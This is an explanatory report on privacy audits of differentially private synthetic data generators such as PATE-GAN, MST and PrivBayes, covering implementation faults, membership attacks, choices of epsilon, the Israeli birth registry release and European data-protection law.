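The team trained each version at epsilon 1 and attacked it using only the synthetic files, without seeing the model. One test used an invented table of four identical records, each with three zeros, and a target record with three ones. The other used the medical records of 858 women screened for cervical cancer, and its target was a real patient, chosen because trial attacks on her record had worked best. In both tests, all six versions had an empirical epsilon well above 1. The second test is more worrying for a hospital because it used real records.

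The team found 19 privacy violations by reading the code. The table also gives each version's accuracy shortfall, which is how much of the published AUC's margin above chance (0.5) it lost, averaged over four datasets.

| Version | Accuracy shortfall | Privacy violations |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors' first release (2019) | 25% | no teachers; no separate subsets; wrong noise; wrong delta; column ranges and label shares taken from the real data |
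| Inventors' second release (2021) | 51% | all teachers trained on the same subset; wrong noise; column ranges taken from the real data |
| Synthcity | 34% | overlapping subsets; wrong accounting; column ranges taken from the real data |
| Alan Turing Institute | 77% | no teachers; no separate subsets; wrong noise; wrong delta |
| Borealis AI | 28% | wrong accounting; column ranges taken from the real data |
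| SmartNoise | 27% | wrong accounting |

PATE-GAN's guarantee depends on each patient affecting only one teacher's vote. Two of the versions have no teachers. In these, a single discriminator trains on every record for a preset number of steps, and the program does not track the privacy budget. In Synthcity, each teacher draws new records in every round, so every teacher eventually trains on all the data and one patient's record could change every vote. In the 2021 release, an indexing error gives every teacher the records meant for the last one, so the patients in that subset influence every vote and the program ignores the rest.

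The code in the 2021 release mistakenly adds noise with a scale of $\lambda$ instead of $1/\lambda$. At the audit's setting of $\lambda = 0.001$, the noise scale was a thousandth of a vote instead of a thousand votes.

An accounting error in Synthcity makes it greatly understate epsilon. The versions from Borealis AI and SmartNoise greatly overstate epsilon because they leave out a logarithm. That should make them stop training too early, which would protect patients, yet both leaked heavily in the audit. Ganev and colleagues suspect that the published privacy analysis is itself wrong. It assigns each vote half the privacy loss that PATE does and omits a condition of the theorem it borrows from PATE. If they are right, a program that followed the paper exactly could still violate its privacy guarantee.

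On the table of credit card transactions, the PATE-GAN paper reported an AUC of 0.874. The six versions scored between 0.50 and 0.74, even though Ganev and colleagues took the best of 25 synthetic files for each classifier. When they gave the 2019 release the exact share of fraudulent transactions in the real data, its score rose to 0.876. Over the four datasets, its accuracy shortfall fell from 25 to 3 percent. The published accuracy may therefore have depended on information that the stated epsilon did not cover, and the version that came closest to it had no teachers.

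The team reported the faults to the developers in June 2024, and none had been fixed by February 2025. The lung cancer study and Synth-MIA both ran PATE-GAN with epsilon set to 1, but their synthetic data may not have had that protection, depending on which code they used.

### What it takes to measure the true epsilon

An audit is *tight* if the empirical epsilon is close to the claimed one. In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) looked for the conditions under which audits are tight. They audited two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DP-WGAN, a private GAN entered in NIST's 2018 contest. Each experiment used 10,000 trained models: 6,000 to prepare the attack, 2,000 to set its threshold and 2,000 to test it. On a server with 32 processor cores, this took from 35 minutes for the faster PrivBayes implementation to more than 14 hours for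 the contest version of MST.

The first tests used tables of 1,000 ordinary records and an attacker who saw only the synthetic file. The empirical epsilon was about zero for the contest versions of MST and DP-WGAN. To check whether these programs were really that private, the team then made the attacker's task easier.

One change was to use tables that give a single record as much influence as possible, with only two records besides the target and sometimes only three columns. In another variant, the attacker had to tell whether the target appeared once or twice. For the PrivBayes program from the company Hazy, at a claimed epsilon of 4, the three-column table gave an empirical epsilon of 1.38, and repeating the target raised it to 2.64. Repetition made no difference for the other PrivBayes program, so the most revealing table depends on the software as well as the algorithm.

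The other change was to give the attacker more access. At a claimed epsilon of 4, the results were:

| Program | Attacker sees only the synthetic file | Attacker with the access needed for a nearly tight audit |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.23, with the model's parameters |
| MST (SmartNoise) | 0.00 | 3.10, with the model's parameters |
| DP-WGAN (contest version) | 0.00 | 3.02, with control over one gradient during training |

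Both results for MST come from the same software at the same setting. An auditor with only the synthetic file would have seen no leak. The stronger attack on MST compares the model's noisy counts with the exact counts for the table that includes the target, and adds up the differences. A small total suggests that the target was in the data.

For DP-WGAN, the attacker had to interfere with training, because even access to the finished discriminator was not enough. At each step, the attacker replaced the target's gradient with a *canary*, a vector whose entries are all zero except one. The attacker then added up the changes in the corresponding parameter over all the steps. This works because DP-SGD spreads its noise over every parameter, so little of it falls on any single one. The attack gave an empirical epsilon of 0.56 at a claimed epsilon of 1 and 8.31 at a claimed epsilon of 10.

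No outsider could tamper with a hospital's training run in this way, but the accountant calculates epsilon for an attacker who sees every noisy update. Testing that epsilon therefore requires an attacker with similar powers.

Audits remained loose at strict privacy settings until 2026. Earlier audits had reported a lower bound of zero for MST at epsilon 1. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) traced this to the rules for selecting the attack's threshold, some of which set it so low that the attack produced many false positives. Their audit chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between true and false positive rates. It used ten identical records and one opposite target, and the attacker saw both the synthetic file and the noisy counts.

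With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.01, the programs' own accounting implies a $\mu$ of 0.45, and the audit measured at least 0.43. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, an attack can reach a true positive rate of at most 11.6 percent if $\mu$ is 0.45, and 11.2 percent if it is 0.43. However, the main audit restricted MST and AIM to counts in single columns, where the two work identically, so it did not test how they privately choose larger marginals. The lower bound is also Bayesian, and such bounds can fail more often than their stated confidence suggests.

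### Faults that code review missed

Annamalai and colleagues found faults in five of the six programs they tested. Synthcity's version of DP-WGAN reused the same random seed in every run. Anyone who knew the seed could reproduce the noise exactly, so the noise gave no privacy protection.

An older version of the DataSynthesizer implementation of PrivBayes added too little noise. The audit gave an empirical epsilon of 2.03 at a claimed epsilon of 1 and 3.92 at a claimed epsilon of 2, so the true epsilon was about twice the claimed value. Only a tight audit can detect an error of this size. The same audit missed the error at a claimed epsilon of 10 because it had too few runs to measure values that large.

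The contest version of DP-WGAN had passed a review by NIST's experts. For epsilons below 0.7, its accountant used the exact number of records to set when training stopped. With a batch size of 1, the program therefore trained for a different number of steps when the target record was present. At a claimed epsilon of 0.1, the empirical epsilon was 35.8. The attack that used only the synthetic file exposed this fault, but the attacks with more access missed it because they examined the discriminator and the fault mainly affected the generator. An auditor who runs only the attack with the most access can therefore miss a serious leak.

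### Column ranges that give patients away

The most common fault in both audits was that programs read each column's minimum, maximum or list of categories directly from the real data. Suppose Mrs Jones is 102 and the next oldest patient is 97. A program that takes the age range from the data can generate patients up to 102 if her record is in the table, but only up to 97 if it is not. One synthetic patient aged 100 shows that her record was in the table, however much noise the program adds later.

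In *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) measured this leak on a table of 4,898 wines. The target was a wine with readings of 289 and 440 in two columns where no other wine exceeded 146.5 and 366.5. They trained MST and PrivBayes at epsilon 1, with and without this wine, and gave the attacker simple summaries of each synthetic column, such as its minimum, maximum and mean. When the programs took the ranges from the data, the attack was almost always right. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025) reports the same near-perfect success regardless of the generator or the method of dividing columns into bins.

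When the team supplied a fixed range from outside, or had the program estimate the range with noise, the attack did no better than chance, with one exception. With a noisy range, the attack still failed when the team raised epsilon to 100 for both the preparation and the generator. It also failed against an unusual wine whose readings lay inside the range of the others. This suggests that the attack mostly detects ranges, so its success against a private generator may reveal little about the generator itself. The team tested only this attack, and others may exploit different leaks.

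To estimate a range privately, the program can count the patients in intervals that double in width, add noise to the counts, and use the range covered by the intervals whose noisy counts are high enough. Ages from 64 to 128 share one interval, which in a hospital contains many patients whether or not Mrs Jones is among them. The estimate uses some of the privacy budget, so it is better to take the range from a published codebook if one gives the possible values of each column.

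### Files that pass a distance test and still leak

Many data holders use a quicker check than an audit, usually *distance to closest record*. This check measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record, then takes the 5th percentile of these distances. It does the same for real records held out of training. The file passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the held-out ones. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading synthetic data vendors rely entirely on tests of this kind to show that their data is private, and the European Commission used them to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

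In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) made more than 10,000 synthetic files from three datasets, using three generators that were not differentially private. In seven of the nine combinations of dataset and generator, every file passed both this test and a stricter one that combined three similarity measures. Yet membership attacks on these files had an AUC above 0.8 for some of the unusual people targeted.

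People who had not been chosen for being unusual were also at risk. In one combination, the team attacked all 1,000 people in the training data. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, even though all the files had passed. In another, where 12 percent of the files failed the stricter test, attacks worked equally well whether or not the team excluded those files, so the test result was not a useful warning.

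The clearest example involves CTGAN and the Adult census table, in which only one person has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in 92 percent of the synthetic files when that person's record was in the training data, and in none when it was absent. An attacker only has to look for the value to infer whether the record was used. The full attack had an AUC of 0.94. If the 92 and 0 percent rates came from 500 runs with the record and 500 without it, the empirical epsilon would be about 4.8.

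All of these files passed the distance tests. Native country is one of 15 columns, so it contributes little to the distance between two records. The synthetic people from "Holland-Netherlands" differed from the real one in other columns, and other synthetic records were closer to that person. The leak resembles the example of Mrs Jones's age range, because whether a value appears in the output depends on one person.

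Distance also works poorly as an attack. Annamalai and colleagues compared two attacks in 24 experiments on ordinary tables. They found violations in 16 experiments with an attack that counts how many synthetic records match the target on various combinations of columns, but in only 7 with an attack that uses the distance to the closest record. In the nine experiments where only the counting attack succeeded, its AUC was at least 0.95, while the distance attack's was about 0.5.

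A distance test can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that synthetic records may lie very close to real ones only because many real people are alike. An audit avoids this mistake because it compares the output with and without the record in the training data.

Finally, the test's score is itself computed from the patients' records. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that vendors show clients the scores for each new file without adding noise. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used the generator and repeated access to such scores to reconstruct entire training records.

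## What to release and what to promise about it

A hospital with a working, audited program still has to decide what the guarantee covers, how strong to make it, and what to publish. It has to settle most of this before training starts, because every attempt on the real data uses some of the privacy budget.

### One guarantee per patient

Suppose the hospital's file has one row per admission, the program guarantees an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million per row, and Mrs Jones has ten admissions. To compare the output with and without all her rows, we remove them one at a time and apply the definition of differential privacy at each step:

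$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{10}\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta\,(1 + e + e^2 + \dots + e^9),$$

where $D'$ is the file without any of her rows. Her epsilon is 10, and her delta is about 12,800 times the stated one, or 1.3 percent. The limit on an attacker's accuracy rises from 73 percent for a patient with one row to practically 100 percent for her. To give her an epsilon of 1, the hospital would have to run the program at 0.1 per row with about a sixteenth of the delta, which makes the noise on an ordinary count ten times larger.

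The alternative is to limit how many rows each patient contributes. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a method for DP-SGD that sets the cap at the median number of rows per person. That would be a bad choice here, because if more than half of the patients have only one admission, the median is one and the capped file has no second admissions to show who was readmitted. Merging each patient's admissions into one row avoids this, as long as the row records whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days.

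A per-patient guarantee in practice protects each patient number. If epsilon is 1 and the hospital registered Mrs Jones twice, her epsilon is 2. A fact that appears in several records, such as a hereditary disease shared by five relatives, is also less protected than a fact in one record. A group of hospitals might want to protect each hospital's entire dataset, but Ponomareva and colleagues point out that current methods typically need tens of thousands of privacy units, and few countries have that many hospitals. They recommend publishing any such compromises along with the data.

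### Three tiers of epsilon

Ponomareva and colleagues sort privacy guarantees into three tiers by epsilon. An epsilon of up to 1 gives strong formal protection. Values up to 10 are reasonable and common in research and practice, but the data holder should also audit the program and remove identifying details from the data. Above 10, the guarantee means little by itself, so these other measures have to provide most of the protection. The tiers apply when epsilon covers everything one person contributed and neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of that person's data.

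The boundaries between tiers are conventions, and the privacy guarantee doesn't change suddenly at an epsilon of 10. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, and that researchers and regulators have not agreed on a safe value. The survey's advice is to choose the lowest tier that still gives usable data.

The achievable tier depends on the method. For tables, methods that target a workload can work in the first two tiers. In the 2025 benchmark, AIM lost little accuracy even at an epsilon of 0.2, so a hospital with a moderate number of columns and a clear list of analyses has little reason to go far above 1. Ponomareva and colleagues consider such low values impractical at present for large diffusion and language models trained with DP-SGD.

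### Publishing records instead of the generator

If the generator is differentially private, publishing it has the same epsilon as publishing a file drawn from it. The file still exposes less, because anyone with the generator can make such a file, but nobody can recover the exact generator from the file.

Suppose the generator produces some rare combination of age, diagnosis and drug once in 100,000 records. A file of 200,000 records would contain two on average, and about one file in seven would contain none, so the file gives only a rough estimate of the probability. Someone with the generator can draw 100 million records and estimate it to within about 3 percent. They can also inspect the network's parameters. Auditors of MST found a leak by inspecting its parameters that they did not find from the synthetic file alone.

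Withholding the generator also limits the damage if the program has a fault. The hospital can check the synthetic file before publishing it, then delete the generator or store it securely. Researchers can no longer request extra records of rare patients, but such records would contain no new information about real patients. If the hospital lets customers query the generator without limit, it loses most of this protection.

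### The Israeli birth registry

In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records of births in 2014, based on the national registry. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe how they designed the release with ministry staff and outside medical researchers. The file has 165,915 rows and six columns: month of birth, mother's age, number of births so far, week of pregnancy, sex and birth weight. Its epsilon is 9.98 and its delta is zero.

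The released records came from PrivBayes, a marginal-based generator, not from a GAN. The candidates included two versions of CTGAN, one trained with DP-SGD and one with teacher votes, but no GAN configuration did well enough in trials on public US birth records. This is limited evidence against GANs, because the trials did not vary the number of discriminator steps per generator update, the setting that mattered most in Bie and colleagues' work. The candidates did not include AIM or MST, because the software library the team used added them too late.

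The privacy unit was one birth. The team left out twins and other multiple births, about 4.6 percent of the total, so that each birth meant one newborn. A mother who gave birth in both January and December has two rows, so her epsilon is about 20 rather than 9.98. But the team defined neighbouring datasets by replacing a record, so 9.98 is a stronger guarantee than it would be under the definition that the three tiers assume.

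Hod and Canetti withheld the model, partly because the software that added the noise had known weaknesses in how it rounded numbers, and the model's exact probabilities might have exposed them. Only the final file and the noisy results of its quality tests left the ministry's secure computing environment.

### Setting acceptance tests in advance

Hod and Canetti first proposed publishing a list of noisy tables. The ministry's staff firmly refused because they wanted one row per birth. But a file of rows looks as if it can answer any question, so the documentation's section on intended use names the types of analysis the data was built for. The team does not promise accuracy for other analyses, such as complex machine learning or the search for anomalies.

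To support these promises, the ministry's staff and the outside researchers helped set eight *acceptance tests*, each with a limit on how far the synthetic file could differ from the real one. These were the limits and the published results:

| Test | Limit | Result | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest error in any count, as a share of all births | 1% | 0.44% | 0.01 |
| largest ratio between real and synthetic single-column counts | 1.4 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
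| mean number of births so far, by group | 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| mean birth weight, by group | 100 g | 28.6 g | 0.17 |
| mean week of pregnancy, by group | 1 week | 0.06 weeks | 0.02 |
| total error in the coefficients of a regression for birth weight | 30 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| difference in that regression's prediction error | 5 g | 0.35 g | 0.04 |
| synthetic records without a similar real one | 5% | 3.9% | 0.01 |

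The tests compare the synthetic file with real births, so each test adds noise to its result and uses some of the privacy budget. The noise explains how the largest error in a mean could come out slightly negative.

A bad file can also pass by luck. The staff wanted all single-column counts to be accurate to within a factor of 2. The team lowered the limit for passing to 1.4, so that a file with any count off by a factor of 2 or more would pass at most 5 percent of the time. The 5 percent applies to a single attempt, so the risk grows when a data holder tries many files.

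The first test covers every cross-table of the six columns, but an error of 0.44 percent is 730 births, so a group of 500, such as very premature babies of mothers in a certain age range, could disappear from a cross-table and the data would still pass. The second test protects small groups better, but only in single columns. A hospital that wants to support research on rare diseases would need tests specific to those patients. These tests would use more of the privacy budget for the same accuracy, because one person has more influence on a small group's average.

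### Paying for failed attempts

The team did not know in advance which settings would pass. In each round, the program picked settings at random, trained a generator at an epsilon of 4, made a file and ran the tests at an epsilon of 0.99. If the file failed any test, the program discarded it and started again.

Under simple composition, ten rounds would have cost an epsilon of 49.9. Hod and Canetti instead used a private selection method by Liu and Talwar, which costs only twice as much as one round, however many rounds it takes. If the program publishes only the first file that passes, the probability of publishing a given file $x$ is

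$$\frac{\Pr[\text{one round produces } x \text{ and } x \text{ passes}]}{\Pr[\text{one round produces a file that passes}]}.$$

Changing one birth record can raise the numerator by a factor of at most $e^{4.99}$ and lower the denominator by at most the same factor. The fraction therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{9.98}$, which gives the published epsilon of 9.98. This bound holds only if the team fixes the limits beforehand and keeps the failed files secret.

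If no configuration can pass, the program runs forever. The team therefore first tried many configurations on the US records and kept those that passed at least 10 percent of the time. In these trials, they also found that their methods would not give good enough data with an epsilon of 1 or less. A hospital without similar public data would find this step harder, though Hod and Canetti suspect that a few known facts about the population might be enough.

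They also report some flaws. The regression on the real data did not depend on the synthetic file, so running it once before the first round would have saved an epsilon of 0.43. One test used half the correct sensitivity, so they had to double its stated epsilon. After looking at the raw data, one of them and a member of the ministry's staff extended the list of implausible records to remove, and the published epsilon does not cover that choice.

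### Records that people will trust

Two of the ministry's requirements were about trust. Some staff worried that people would see synthetic data as "fake" or as a government attempt to hide something. In response, the last of the eight tests tries to pair each synthetic birth with a different real one that has the same month, sex and number of earlier births, and differs by at most one step in one of the other three columns. About 96 percent of the synthetic births had such a partner. Hod and Canetti suspect that this test adds little to accuracy beyond the others, but it eased the objections.

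Other officials insisted that no row be unique, because a unique row looks like a real person. To make every row appear at least twice, the program deletes about half of the unique rows and duplicates the rest. This is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but the team does not count it as protection either. It also makes the data on the rarest kinds of birth less reliable, because the rows that stay in the file are chosen at random.

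The synthetic records must resemble real births, but nobody should be able to mistake one for a particular real birth. Meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet, and neither affects the differential privacy guarantee.

### Checking findings on the original data

Acceptance tests cannot cover every question, and researchers want to know whether a finding holds for real patients. In *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?* (Rosenblatt, Howe and Stoyanovich, 2024), 17 people who work with data in fields such as economics, medicine, education and public policy discussed how they would use differentially private synthetic data. Most did not use it and would do so only as a last resort. All said that someone must validate the synthetic data against real data, but they disagreed on how.

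The researchers interviewed worried that noise would lead to wrong decisions about individuals or underrepresented groups. All of them also saw a benefit in synthetic data, because it could open up records that researchers otherwise could not use. Only 17 people were interviewed, all based in the United States and 13 of them working in universities, so the interviews are better evidence of what concerns such researchers have than of how common those concerns are.

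Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend giving researchers access to data in stages, which they compare to a driver's license. A researcher would start with a highly private but inaccurate file. Promising results and careful handling of the data would then count towards an application for more accurate data, or for the original records.

The hospital could also offer to run a researcher's analysis on the real data and return a noisy answer. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noise on a count is typically about 14 patients, which hardly matters in a group of 20,000. Fifty such checks would use a total epsilon of 5 under simple composition, so the hospital needs to set aside part of its privacy budget for them from the start. Answering without noise would break the privacy guarantee, even if the hospital only confirmed that a synthetic result was "close".

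### Anonymity under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, but not to anonymous information. If a synthetic file is anonymous, the hospital can share it without the law's restrictions. Training the generator still counts as processing personal data, no matter how private the result is.

Ganev and De Cristofaro's 2026 analysis covers the GDPR in the EU and the UK. Regulators there assess anonymity by three risks, and the analysis links each to an attack that can test for it:

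| Risk | Meaning | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| singling out | isolating one person in the data | differencing: comparing the model's behaviour with and without that person's record |
| linkability | connecting records or datasets to identify a person | membership inference |
| inference | deducing an unknown fact about a person | attribute inference |

An attack that reconstructs whole records is evidence of all three risks. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the risks are absent, because the attacks cover only some forms of each risk. For instance, membership inference does not test whether someone can match a synthetic record to an outside database.

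Differentially private data can arguably be called anonymous because the law does not require zero risk. The legal test is what someone could do with the means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. Differential privacy weakens all of these attacks, and Cohen and Nissim have proved that it protects against a formal version of singling out. Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that properly applied differential privacy can reduce all three risks enough for both the model and its data to count as anonymous.

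They also argue that the assessment should start with the model. If one file looks harmless, that is no evidence that the next file from the same generator will be, which matters when customers can query the generator. They cite the European Data Protection Board's opinion that assessments of AI models should consider direct access to the model and up-to-date attacks. A claim of differential privacy does not remove the need for this assessment, since epsilon may be very large or the code may be faulty.

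The two arguments are compatible, because differential privacy is a property of how the model was trained. How each applies depends on what the hospital publishes. If it releases one file and deletes the generator, a test that gives the attacker the generator will overstate the risk. If it sells access to the generator, testing a single file will understate the risk. In either case, the analysis gives no epsilon below which data becomes legally anonymous.

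### What regulators advise

According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, regulators have begun to treat synthetic data as a way to protect privacy but have not issued specific rules for it. The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, asks whether a motivated and competent intruder with suitable resources could identify someone. It suggests combining synthetic data with differential privacy to protect outliers.

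Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission has published more detailed advice, though it has no force in Europe. The commission's *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024, revised July 2026) warns that synthetic data is "not inherently risk-free" and tells organisations to settle the purpose, the acceptable risk and the expected usefulness before generating anything, much as the Israeli team did. For a public release, they may have to put protection ahead of usefulness. If they share the data with selected recipients, a contract can forbid attempts to identify people.

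The guide also suggests removing outliers from the source data. This protects the most exposed patients, but it removes the rare cases that some researchers need. The choice of whom to remove depends on the real records, so a hospital that wants a valid epsilon has to make that choice with a differentially private method or use a rule fixed in advance.

European regulators expect data holders to repeat their assessments as attacks improve. A hospital can switch off access to a generator if a new attack succeeds, but it cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded.
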